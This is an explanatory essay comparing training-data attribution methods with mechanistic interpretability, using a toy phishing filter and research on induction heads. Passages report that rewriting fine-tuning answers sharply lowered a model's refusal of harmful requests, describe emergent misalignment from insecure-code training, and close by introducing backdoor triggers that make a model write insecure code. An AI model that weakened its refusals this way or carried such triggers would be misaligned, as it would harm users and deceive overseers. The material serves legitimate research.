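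The two-feature phishing filter shows how little removing one example at a time can reveal. In its training data, 45 of the 50 messages with a jumbled link were phishing, so after full training it gives a message with a jumbled link a 0.9 probability of being phishing. Without one of the 45, the probability would be 44/49, or about 0.898, so each has an influence of only 0.002. Adding up these influences predicts that removing all 45 would lower the probability by only 0.09. In fact, it would fall practically to zero, because every remaining message with a jumbled link would be genuine. The filter's response depends almost entirely on the 45 messages as a group, even though removing any one of them hardly changes it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, mention the same weakness among several objections to this method.

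### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining a large model once for each of its examples would cost far too much. The usual substitute is the influence function, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces to robust statistics. Frank Hampel used it in 1974 to study how much a statistical estimate depends on individual data points, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Instead of removing a training example, we imagine that it counts slightly more in the loss, and work out how fast the loss on a test example would then change. The answer is

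*−∇L(train)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(test)*

and its parts are as follows.

- ∇L(train) is the list of gradients for the training example, one for each weight in the finished network.
- H, the Hessian, is a table that records how each gradient changes as each weight changes, averaged over all the training data. It measures the curvature of the loss. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the example's push on the weights into the distance they would move. They move far where the loss is nearly flat and only a little where it curves steeply.
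- ∇L(test) shows how much the loss on the test example would change with each weight.
- The raised T means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results, which gives a single number.

A negative result means that giving the training example more weight would lower the test loss, so the example helped. Sindlinger and colleagues omit the minus sign because they want the effect of removing the example, which has the opposite sign.

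A model with one weight, θ, is enough to try this out. It always predicts θ and trains on the numbers 2, 4 and 9, with the loss ½(θ − x)² for each number x. The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 5. Removing 9 would lower the mean to 3, a change of −2.

The influence function predicts a smaller change. The gradient is θ − x, which for the number 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. The curvature is 1, because the gradient rises by one when θ rises by one. So giving 9 slightly more weight would raise θ at a rate of 4 per unit of added weight. Each number has a weight of ⅓ in the average loss, so removing 9 should change θ by −⅓ × 4 = −1.33.

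The two answers differ because the estimate uses the slope at the starting point for the whole change in weight. If 9 counts w times as much as each of the other numbers, the mean is (6 + 9w)/(2 + w), and its slope is 12/(2 + w)². The slope is 1.33 when w is 1 but rises to 3 as w falls to 0, because each further reduction is a larger share of the remaining total weight.

The error shrinks as the data set grows. With n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is two thirds here but 99.9% with a thousand numbers. But removing a group can leave a large error even in a large data set. If we remove a fifth of the numbers at once, the estimate is 80% of the true change, however large the data set is.

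To use the full formula, suppose the test example is 3. The test loss is ½(5 − 3)² = 2 and its gradient is 2, so the influence is −(−4) × 1 × 2 = 8. Removing 9 should therefore lower the test loss by a third of 8, or 2.67, to −0.67, which is impossible because a squared loss can't be negative. The loss actually falls to 0.

### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with 13,000 weights has a Hessian with 169 million entries. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with as many as 52 billion parameters. The full Hessian of the largest model would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, making it too large for any computer to store or invert.

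They used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores the curvature between different layers and treats each layer's part of the Hessian as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, but the two small matrices together have only two million. The eigenvalue correction then measures the steepness of the loss along the approximation's main directions and adjusts the approximation to match. Sindlinger and colleagues found that this correction didn't clearly improve their results, so they used K-FAC without it.

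Even a better approximation wouldn't fix the formula itself, which assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Developers usually stop training earlier, and the loss of a large network is flat or curves downward in some directions. The standard fixes make the Hessian invertible but, according to Sindlinger and colleagues, the formula then no longer estimates quite the effect of removing an example. However, Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove, without assuming a bowl-shaped loss, that over long enough training influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation, a method that takes more computation because it follows an example's effect through every step of a training run.

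### The average run and the actual run

If training is partly random, there is no single answer to what would have happened without a particular example. Developers might retrain with new starting weights and a new order of examples, or they might repeat the original run exactly except for the missing example. Biderman and colleagues point out in *Position* that examples that come later in training have a larger influence, so the answer depends on whether the order stays the same. They complain that researchers often confuse the two experiments.

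A training example's average influence can differ greatly from its influence on a particular run. Suppose a filter gives a certain message a score of 0.6 on every training run that includes one odd email. Without that email, half of the runs give 0.3 and the other half give 0.9. The average is still 0.6, so the email has no influence on average, even though it changed the score by 0.3 in each run that included it.

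Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose describing how a training example changes the whole distribution of results across training runs. In a small curve-fitting experiment with a network, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead study a particular training run. They fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so that only the removal of examples can change the result. They then compute the influence function exactly by working backward through all of training. To test the method, they retrained without various random 1% subsets of the data and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. For an image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B,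 it was 0.97, while existing methods, including one based on EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. The predictions were less accurate when they removed 20% of the data, as we would expect from the example of the mean.

Achieving this accuracy takes three to five times as much computation per test example as training the model once. The method also works only if small changes to the data have smooth effects on the result, which isn't true of many standard training procedures. Starting the attribution a few hundred steps into training can avoid this problem, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data used before that.

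Dretske's account concerns the particular training run, since a rat's own training matters to its behavior, not the average rat's. In Ilyas and Engstrom's experiment, the retrained network shares the original's starting weights, so it also meets the condition for counting as the same individual. The average across runs is more useful to a developer planning a new model, because nobody can know in advance how the random choices will turn out.

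For broad categories of text, the two questions may have similar answers. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared several training runs of language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. The contributions of different domains of text rose and fell in much the same way in every run except one, in which learning failed. The order of the data seemed to matter somewhat more than the starting weights. The effects of single documents could still vary a lot between runs.

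### What the high-scoring examples contain

Grosse and colleagues read the most influential training examples and found that many shared only surface features with the test text, though the similarities seemed more abstract for larger models. Engineers who look up such examples usually expect to find text that obviously taught the behavior. Sindlinger and colleagues designed a more controlled test of whether the examples have the relevant property.

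They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on all the text and another on the same text with the pattern filtered out. One pattern involved words like "anymore", which fit in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". At the largest size, the model trained on all the text preferred the correct sentence 86% of the time. The model trained without the pattern did so 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This showed that the filtered sentences mattered, so they then checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest attribution scores contained the pattern.

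The results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the pattern. The best figures were about 51% for "anymore" and similar words, and for the word order of certain questions. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the share was only 30%, while a keyword search that didn't use the model found reflexives 100% of the time.

The researchers got even these figures by ranking training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct test sentence and on an incorrect partner. Without the partner, the rankings for reflexives and for words like "anymore" were much less useful. An engineer who wants to explain an ordinary output has no such partner and may not know which feature of the output to vary.

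A high-scoring sentence without the pattern is not necessarily a mistake. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the sentences without the pattern were indirectly relevant in ways like this. The test therefore measures whether influential sentences have the expected property, and an accurate measure of influence could fail it.

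Facts were even harder to attribute. For models trained on Wikipedia, 19% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", and 66% mentioned only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which may have scored high because the researchers had adjusted the scores for gradient size. Filtering out the sentences that mentioned both halves, along with many that mentioned one, lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. Filtering sometimes helped with other facts. Without the sentences about Warsaw, a model could correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital, apparently because Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

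These models seem to have learned many facts at least partly from something other than sentences stating them. The researchers trained each model only once, though, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Disagreement between methods

Influence functions are one family of attribution methods. Three others score a training document by its similarity to the test text, measured by the model's internal states, by a separate text-comparison model, or by the words the two texts share. These usually take much less computation. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from these four families. They fine-tuned seven base models on each of five data sets and used every method to score 1,000 random documents for each of the resulting 35 models.

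Methods from different families mostly disagreed. The rank correlation between gradient-based methods and those using a separate text-comparison model was negligible. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method was based on shared words and the other on a separate model.

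Even the better figures need some care. For each test text, the researchers fitted a new rule to predict one method's scores from the other's, and the rule could reverse the order. So one method could predict another well while ranking the documents in nearly the opposite order. This may partly explain why influence functions and simple gradient comparisons predicted each other's choices well even though their full rankings hardly correlated.

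Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the families capture different notions of influence. They may be right, but some may instead be poor estimates of the same quantity. If influence is the change that would follow from removing an example, each experiment has one right answer, so two methods that disagree can't both be correct. The comparison can't show which method is better because the models weren't retrained without the documents.

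When the methods first looked for similar documents, they often matched on features that have little to do with content. The method based on shared words grouped documents that used the same prompt template. Several others grouped refusals of dangerous requests with statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date, perhaps because in both the model says what it can't do. Such disagreement between methods would matter in a dispute about paying the owners of training data. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose whichever method supported their claim.

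### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting examples

If influence scores identify what shaped a behavior, changing the high-scoring examples should change the behavior. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* with four open models of one to seven billion parameters. The main behavior they studied was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world. They used EK-FAC to score all the fine-tuning examples against 300 such questions. One high-scoring example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with an answer explaining that she was fictional.

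They then changed 2.5% of the data and fine-tuned each model again, keeping the data in the same order. In some runs they deleted the selected examples, and in others they made them count double. Neither had a consistent effect, and abstention sometimes changed in the wrong direction. Making the examples count for more or less than double didn't produce a clear pattern either. But when they kept the questions and rewrote the answers, abstention rose or fell as intended, and by more than when they rewrote random examples.

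A second experiment, on refusals of harmful requests, shows how large the effects were. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, which tests such refusals, before any change to the data. After each change, it scored as follows.

| Change to the data | Examples that should strengthen refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Count them double | 0.816 | 0.853 |
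| Rewrite the answers as refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the answers to do the opposite | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that attribution predicted would matter did less damage than deleting random ones, and counting them twice lowered the score, though it was expected to raise it. Rewriting their answers to show the opposite behavior had by far the largest effect. However, rewriting the answers as refusals lowered the model's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

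Luo and colleagues argue that influence scores pick out important examples, and that deletion is a poor way to show it. This may be good advice for someone who wants to change a model, but it doesn't establish what caused the original behavior. Suppose an experimenter gave the rat a shock instead of food a few of the times it pressed the lever. The shocks might have a large effect on what it learned, but that wouldn't show that the food they replaced had mattered much. Rewriting a training example likewise replaces it with a new one. Only deletion compares the actual training with the same training minus some examples, and here it revealed very little.

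One possible reason is that the model learned the same thing from the remaining examples, just as the filter learns almost as much from 44 phishing messages as from 45. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence with a certain pattern, the effect was large. Another possibility is that the EK-FAC scores were inaccurate, which would fit Ilyas and Engstrom's results for Gemma-2B. Both may be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

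Deletion has worked better for single sentences in small models. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the usual direction of the calculation. They train one copy of the finished model slightly towards the generated sentence and another slightly away from it. The training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies get the highest scores. The method assumes that if training on the output would change the loss on a passage, training on the passage changed the output.

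Researchers tested this assumption on a model trained on two million tokens of literature. For four generated sentences, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-scoring passages and retrained the model from scratch. This raised the loss on the sentences more than removing passages chosen by three other methods. The result is good evidence that the passages mattered, though four sentences is a small sample.

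Most of their comparisons used a test that needed less computation. They trained the finished model for one more step on the highest-scoring passages and measured how much the probability of the sentence changed. With a single Wikipedia passage, a keyword search produced the largest change, 159%, compared with 134% for their own method. With 20 literary passages, their method produced a change of 471%, compared with 104% for the keyword search and 43% for random passages. They take this to show that an author's style comes from many passages rather than one. But the extra step measures the effect of training the finished model on a passage again, which may differ from the passage's effect during the original training.

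### Attribution to a concept

A single output contains a lot besides the behavior of interest. Suppose a model gives violent advice to someone who wants revenge, and also mentions identity checks and privacy law. An influence function measures how training examples affected the probability of that exact text. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found that the highest-scoring training examples for a response like this one were about topics such as legal terms and tax relief.

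Their alternative is to attribute a concept. They first find a direction in the network's activations that goes with a trait they call "evil", which means a pattern of values across many units that tends to appear when the model behaves that way. In the influence formula, they replace ∇L(test) with the gradient of how strongly the activations point in this direction. For the advice on revenge, the highest-scoring examples now involved subjects like slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and they came mostly from the half of the training data that the researchers knew to be bad. (The formula works for anything that changes smoothly with the weights, including the activity of a circuit, a group of components that together carry out a computation.)

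The main experiments concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Kowal and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in equal parts, scored them all, and trained new models without the highest-scoring ones. A language model then rated how "evil" the new models' answers were. Removing the examples picked by Concept Influence lowered the ratings more than removing those picked by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the highest-scoring examples raised the ratings. With insecure code, the rating rose roughly tenfold from about 1%.

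A much simpler method often did nearly as well. It scores an example by how strongly the example's text activates the "evil" direction before fine-tuning. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. On a real collection of conversations, fine-tuning on everything raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 but also raised its "evil" rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the simple method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score with an "evil" rating of 0.8.

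This is an impressive result for a method that measures how closely an example resembles the trait and doesn't estimate what removing the example would do. Resemblance was a good guide when the bad examples looked like the bad behavior, as with harmful medical advice, but it sometimes failed completely when they didn't, as with wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The evidence that the examples had any effect comes from retraining without them, which tests the removed examples as a group and doesn't show what each one contributed.

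### What a high score leaves unexplained

An accurate influence score measures how much a response depended on an example, so it tells us something about structuring causes. A score's accuracy depends on how the weights were produced, but the usual formula doesn't check this. It takes the finished weights and a set of examples, and assumes that training on those examples produced those weights. If an engineer typed in a phishing filter's weights to match those of the filter fully trained on the 100 messages, the formula would give each message practically the same score for both filters. The true influence of every message on the typed filter is zero, because nobody trained it. Methods that follow the actual training run, such as Ilyas and Engstrom's, can't make this mistake because the typed filter has no training run to follow.

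Influence is also measured for a whole example, which may have many features. Kowal and colleagues complain that lists of top examples don't reveal which features of the examples were important. Sindlinger and colleagues similarly warn that an example may score high because of something that merely tends to accompany the property of interest. In the version of the filter where the word "verify" accompanied every jumbled link but had a fixed weight of zero, a message's influence wouldn't show whether the word or the link had mattered, but editing the message would. If the developers replaced "verify" in one phishing message and retrained, the filter would still give a jumbled link a probability of 0.9. If they tidied the message's link instead, the probability would fall to 0.898, as if they had removed the message. This is a better use of rewriting than changing the answer, because it isolates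 a feature of the training that actually took place.

Even then, we wouldn't know that the example had its effect because of what it showed about the world, as Dretske's account requires. Suppose one of the 45 messages labeled "phishing" was a legitimate shop's newsletter, labeled by mistake. Removing it would lower the probability by the same 0.002 as removing a real phishing message. The scores can't separate correctly labeled examples from mislabeled ones that changed the filter in the same direction, so someone has to check the labels against the facts.

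The scores also don't show what any state represents. Concept Influence attributes a trait such as "evil" by name, but the researchers chose and named the direction before they calculated any scores, so the method relies on their interpretation and can't confirm it. The scores would be the same for the phishing filter and for its counterpart trained on gambling advertisements, whatever their states represent.

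## Explaining behavior by internal mechanisms and by how they formed

An influence score links a training example to an output but doesn't describe what happens inside the network in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that out by studying what the components of a trained network do, usually without looking at its training data. Other researchers think that nobody fully understands a mechanism until they know why training produced it, even if the mechanism seems to explain the network's behavior without reference to its history.

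### The case for looking only at the finished model

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network's internal mechanisms contain the reasons for its predictions. They contrast this with treating the network as an oracle. People can believe an oracle's prediction only for reasons unrelated to its content, such as the oracle's past accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count knowledge of a model's training among these reasons.

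Suppose an AI system advises an investor to buy a company's stock. She may know that the system's earlier tips did well, but she learns nothing about the company from that. She would rather know whether the system was responding to the company's rising sales or to an enthusiastic press release. This is a good argument for looking inside the model before relying on its advice. But facts about training can also bear on the company itself. If she learns that the training data ended before the company lost its biggest customer, she has a reason to doubt the tip.

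A complete record of the network's calculations is always available. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation and note that it formally proves that the input produces the output. They still consider it a poor explanation because it is neither short nor illuminating. A good explanation has to describe the computation in terms of the features the network learned, and it has to get the steps right as well as the result. For example, a program that multiplies a number by 9 gives the same answer as one that multiplies it by 10 and subtracts the original number. "It multiplies by 9" predicts the output of both programs but describes the steps of only one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider an explanation faithful to the steps if the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the network's own.

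They also define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace an unbroken chain of causes, and make predictions that could prove false. Explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", don't qualify. Neither would an explanation that cites the function a state acquired by recruitment.

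Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that activations can represent things. They adopt three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, and none of them involves history. The state for jumbled links in the fully trained two-feature filter meets all three.

- *Information.* The activation must carry information about the property. This one is active for 90% of phishing messages and 10% of genuine ones.
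- *Use.* Removing the information must make the network worse at its task. If an engineer held this activation at zero, every message would get a probability of 0.1, and the filter could no longer tell phishing from genuine mail.
- *Misrepresentation.* Inserting the activation where it doesn't belong must make the network more likely to mistake the input for one with the property. Copying the active state into a genuine message without a jumbled link raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

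A filter with the same weights typed in by hand would also meet Harding's conditions, although on Dretske's account its state has no content. Harding's conditions therefore allow a state to misrepresent something without having a history. But like Dretske's account, they don't settle whether the state represents jumbled links or phishing.

### Testing a proposed mechanism

Researchers can test a claim about a mechanism by intervening on it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe the theory behind many of these tests, which is called causal abstraction. It compares the network with a simpler causal model that people can understand. The simpler model is an abstraction of the network if

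1. researchers can sort the network's units into groups and assign each group to a variable in the simpler model, and
2. interventions on a group correspond systematically to interventions on its variable.

The phishing filter adds 2 for a jumbled link and 1.5 for a password request, has a bias of −2.5, and flags messages with a probability above 0.7, so a simple model of it is "flag if the message has both features". Suppose that two hidden units each have an activation of 1 when there is a jumbled link, and contribute 1.2 and 0.8 to the sum. To test whether this pair corresponds to the variable "has a jumbled link", an engineer records both activations for a message with such a link and copies them into a run on a message that only requests a password. The sum becomes 1.2 + 0.8 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1, the probability rises to 0.73, and the filter flags the message, as the simple model predicts.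 If she copies only the first activation, the sum is 0.2, the probability is 0.55, and the filter doesn't flag the message. The variable therefore corresponds to the pair rather than to either unit alone.

She did not need to see any training emails to learn how the filter uses jumbled links, which is the best evidence that the explanation lies in the finished model. She can also rerun the filter as often as she likes and change any activation exactly, whereas biologists can rarely do either with a brain.

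Finding the right simple model is harder for a large network. Researchers look for a circuit that reproduces the behavior, leaves out nothing relevant and includes nothing unnecessary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that these aims conflict and that researchers can't always meet them all. They also cite two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and published contradictory explanations, each of which seemed valid. How precise an explanation should be depends partly on its use. Guaranteeing that a system is safe requires more detail than steering it roughly.

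Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that studies of circuits usually offer no general principles about which circuits a network is likely to have. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved. They suggest that research on how networks develop may supply some of the missing principles.

### Structures left over from early training

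Biderman and colleagues want to make that research central. In *Position*, they complain that developers too often wait until a model is trained and then patch its faults. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", and OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. In Dretske's terms, the company changed the triggering cause but left the product of the structuring cause unchanged, so the pictures became more varied while the model still associated CEOs with white men.

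Naomi Saphra, a co-author of *Position*, had already argued in 2023 for treating a model as a snapshot of a process. A good reason to do so is that some structures in a finished network are left over from an earlier stage. The clearest example is selective neurons, units in an image classifier that become active for one class of image, such as buses. Researchers once hoped to understand whole networks by finding such units. But in 2021, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos reported that selective neurons damaged performance, and in 2023 Ranadive and colleagues showed that they were a remnant of early training.

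An engineer who finds a bus neuron might assume that the network uses it to recognize buses. A defender of the mechanist view can correctly reply that she should have tested this by silencing the neuron, which would have shown her that it is useless even if she knew nothing about training. But to explain why the network has a useless neuron that responds so neatly to buses, she needs to know how the network was trained.

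Neurons left over from earlier in training are also awkward for Dretske's account. If training once gave a neuron control over the output because the neuron indicated buses, the neuron acquired the function of indicating them. It may keep that function after losing control, and then its content no longer explains anything the network does.

Other structures become less important during training but remain useful. Biderman and colleagues cite a finding that language models rely less on components called induction heads for a task as they memorize the task in their weights. An account of the mechanism that is correct at one checkpoint may therefore be out of date at a later one.

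They also warn that some methods find plausible features even in networks with random weights. An interpretation that looks just as convincing before training is unlikely to describe something the network learned. Comparing the trained network with its starting point is a simple way to use its history, and can expose a mistake that examining the trained network alone might miss.

### What an induction head does

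Induction heads make a good test of the two approaches because researchers know a lot about how they work and how they form. Language models contain many attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head gives different weights to the positions before it and brings forward information from those with high weights. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Dr. Finch" and "Dr." appears again later, the induction head makes "Finch" more probable as the next word.

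This typically takes two steps. First, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before, so the position of "Finch" records that "Dr." preceded it. Then, when the model reaches the second "Dr.", the induction head gives a high weight to positions that followed an earlier "Dr." and raises the probability of the token there. The same procedure works for sequences of random tokens, which the model can't have memorized.

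This is a satisfying explanation of why a model wrote "Finch" on a particular occasion. The earlier "Dr. Finch" and the new "Dr." are part of the triggering cause, and the head is part of the standing condition that lets them have this effect. Researchers can check the explanation by disabling the head and seeing whether "Finch" becomes less probable. But the explanation doesn't cover why language models have such heads, which no programmer put there.

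### Tracing induction heads to training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training text responsible for forming a particular head. They used the influence formula, but replaced the loss on a test example with a measure of how strongly the head favored the correct next token in repeated random sequences. They also restricted the calculation to the head's own weights. A high score therefore means that a training sample should help form that head.

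They trained models from the Pythia family with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, and saved checkpoints often enough to follow each head as it formed. To measure a head's progress, they gave the model a short random sequence twice in a row. The induction score is the average share of the head's attention from the second copy that goes to the correct place in the first. It was around 0.1 before the head formed, then rose steeply to between 0.4 and 0.5. In the smallest model, they scored every sample from steps 1,000 to 1,999, just over a million, and selected the top 100,000.

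Then they repeated the training. In some runs, they ignored the gradients from the selected samples, which effectively deleted them. In others, they trained on extra copies of them. The deleted samples made up at most 10% of those in the period studied, and everything else followed the original Pythia setup, including the data order and random seeds.

- Deleting the high-scoring samples delayed or weakened the formation of induction heads.
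- Repeating them made the heads form sooner.
- Deleting or repeating the same number of random samples made almost no difference.

The results were similar for previous-token heads.

Many of the highest-scoring samples were text that a person would consider junk, including computer code, LaTeX formulas, database entries and a long string that repeated "Aczg". They were all repetitive, and an induction head can exploit repetition. But the repetition of short phrases did not fully explain their effect. When Chen and colleagues added other samples with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for features such as subject area, the effect was smaller than with the high-scoring samples.

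They also extracted patterns from 2,000 high-scoring samples for the smallest model and used a language model to write programs that generated new text with those patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score in all four models by the end of the period studied.

| Model | Score with ordinary training | Score with added patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 |
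| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Patterns from the largest model's own high-scoring samples raised its score only to 0.521, and patterns from the smallest model worked better. What helps an induction head form seems to depend more on the structure of the text than on the particular model.

The method measures a sample's direct effect on one head, so it leaves out text that helped indirectly by improving the previous-token head that the induction head depends on. Chen and colleagues also calculated scores for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, where the repetition in the top samples looked more abstract. Retraining those models would have cost too much, so the causal evidence comes only from very small models.

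### Why the altered runs ended up alike

Deleting the high-scoring samples delayed the induction heads but did not prevent them from forming. The induction scores eventually reached similar levels whether the researchers had deleted the samples or repeated them, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they describe the samples as necessary for the circuit's development.

The two-feature filter shows how examples can affect the speed of learning but not its outcome. With the usual 100 messages, the first update to the weight for jumbled links is 0.2. If every message with a jumbled link counts double, the first update is about 0.27, and if each counts half, it is about 0.13. In all three cases, the weight eventually settles at 4.4 because 90% of the messages with jumbled links are phishing. To change where the weight settles, we would have to change that proportion.

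Similarly, the high-scoring samples seem to determine how fast induction heads form, while the general distribution of the data explains why they form at all. Ordinary text repeats names, phrases and formatting, so a head that continues earlier patterns lowers the loss on many samples. If any one of these samples were removed, the rest would still push the weights in the same direction.

Two further experiments support this. When the researchers randomly ignored 95% of the samples while the head was forming, its score still rose noticeably. They also replaced the high-scoring samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-scoring ones from earlier or later in training, which worked much better than random replacements. Helpful text was spread evenly through the data, so no special batch arrived just before the head appeared.

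A steady cause can have a sudden effect like this even in the three-unit network. Suppose both of its weights start at 0.01, and we train it repeatedly on the same example, with an input of 5, a target of 1 and a step size of 0.1.

| Training steps | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

The output hardly changes at first because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight, and both weights are tiny. Then each makes the other grow faster. An engineer who looked for the cause in the data from steps 7 to 9 would find the same example as in earlier steps. An induction head likewise needs several parts that are of little use without one another, which may be why it appears abruptly.

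The evidence for the role of the general distribution is still partly indirect. Chen and colleagues deleted only the most helpful samples, and only during a limited period early in training, so plenty of repetitive text remained. A more direct test would remove as much repetition as possible from all of training and check whether induction heads still formed. The result also may not apply to everything a model learns. If only a few documents mention an obscure fact, removing them could well change whether the model ever learns it.

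The convergence suggests one reason why deleting influential examples made so little difference in Luo and colleagues' experiments on refusal and abstention. They tested the models after fine-tuning was complete. If the deleted examples mainly affected how quickly the behavior developed, a test at the end could have missed their effect.

Dretske's account fits this case fairly well when applied to the distribution as a whole. An earlier "Dr. Finch" is a fairly reliable sign that "Finch" will follow the next "Dr.", and training gave the induction head control over the output because signs of this kind are reliable in text generally. This regularity plays the same role as the correlation between jumbled links and phishing. The string of "Aczg" means nothing, but it contributed to the head's formation because it was an instance of the same regularity.

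### When the two explanations compete

Many apparent disagreements between the two approaches go away once we specify the question.

| Question | What answers it | What the answer is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model write "Finch" here? | The prompt and the heads that processed it | Predicting what happens if someone edits the prompt or disables a head |
| Why does the model have induction heads at all? | The repetition in its training text | Predicting whether another model will have them |
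| Why did they form so early in this run? | Particular samples, such as extra repetitive text | Speeding up or delaying their formation |
| Why is this head the strongest induction head and not another? | Probably chance features of the run, such as its starting weights | Little, unless someone needs to edit this model |

The last question is easy to confuse with the second. In the smallest Pythia model, samples that scored highly for one induction head also affected the other induction heads. In the largest, changing the data weakened some heads and strengthened others, and one head stopped behaving like an induction head. So the training text may explain why the model has this mechanism but not which head carries it out. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a claim about one numbered neuron is at the wrong level if that neuron's role varies between models. That is right for a general theory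 of networks, but an engineer who wants to disable a mechanism in one particular model has to know which neurons or heads to change.

The explanations do compete when someone uses a mechanism's history to explain how it works now, or its current use to explain why it formed. Even if training shaped a neuron to detect buses, the finished network may not use it that way. An experiment on the finished network should take precedence over the history here, because training affects the network's present behavior only through the weights. Similarly, a circuit's usefulness for a task doesn't show that the network has the circuit for that reason. The circuit may have formed for another reason and become useful for the task later. No experiment on the finished weights can rule this out, but earlier checkpoints or retraining might.

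Sometimes both kinds of experiment bear on the same claim. Researchers have long suspected that induction heads are largely responsible for in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Chen and colleagues measured this ability by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than over the first 50. Deleting the high-scoring samples made the models worse at in-context learning, and repeating them made it better. These results alone don't establish that induction heads are responsible, because repetitive text might improve in-context learning in some other way, and the researchers acknowledge that there may be such hidden factors. But in 2025, Crosbie and Shutova found that disabling induction heads in trained models also made them worse at learning from a few examples in the prompt. Repetitive training text can't explain that result, because the heads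 were disabled after training, so the models being compared had the same training.

The historical explanation also depends on the mechanistic one. Chen and colleagues couldn't have traced the origins of induction heads without earlier work on what these heads do, because the calculation needs a measure of whether a head is performing that function. The mechanistic explanation depends less on the historical one, since the engineer with the phishing filter could test her causal model without any training data.

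Editing a trained model's mechanism is a faster way to change its behavior than changing the training data. An engineer can disable a head in seconds, but the change applies to only one set of weights, and the next model will probably develop induction heads again. Changing the data can affect every later model, as the patterns taken from the smallest Pythia model did. But the higher scores in that experiment may show only that the heads formed sooner, since the other altered runs ended up at similar levels. Developers who want a lasting difference may have to change the data distribution as a whole.

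Biderman and colleagues propose judging the study of training by whether it lets people predict a model's properties, then intervene during training, and eventually design a training process that reliably produces the properties they want. Developers can already predict a large model's loss fairly well before training it, but they are much further from being able to design the process. For example, nobody has yet found a way to train an image generator so that the share of women it shows in each profession matches the real share. Training it on images with the real proportions isn't enough.

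## Backdoored models as a test of the distinction

Developers can often train a model to respond to a particular cue with a particular behavior. A behavior trained to appear only with such a cue is called a backdoor, and the cue is called the backdoor trigger. For example, a model might write insecure code only when an odd string of characters appears in the request.

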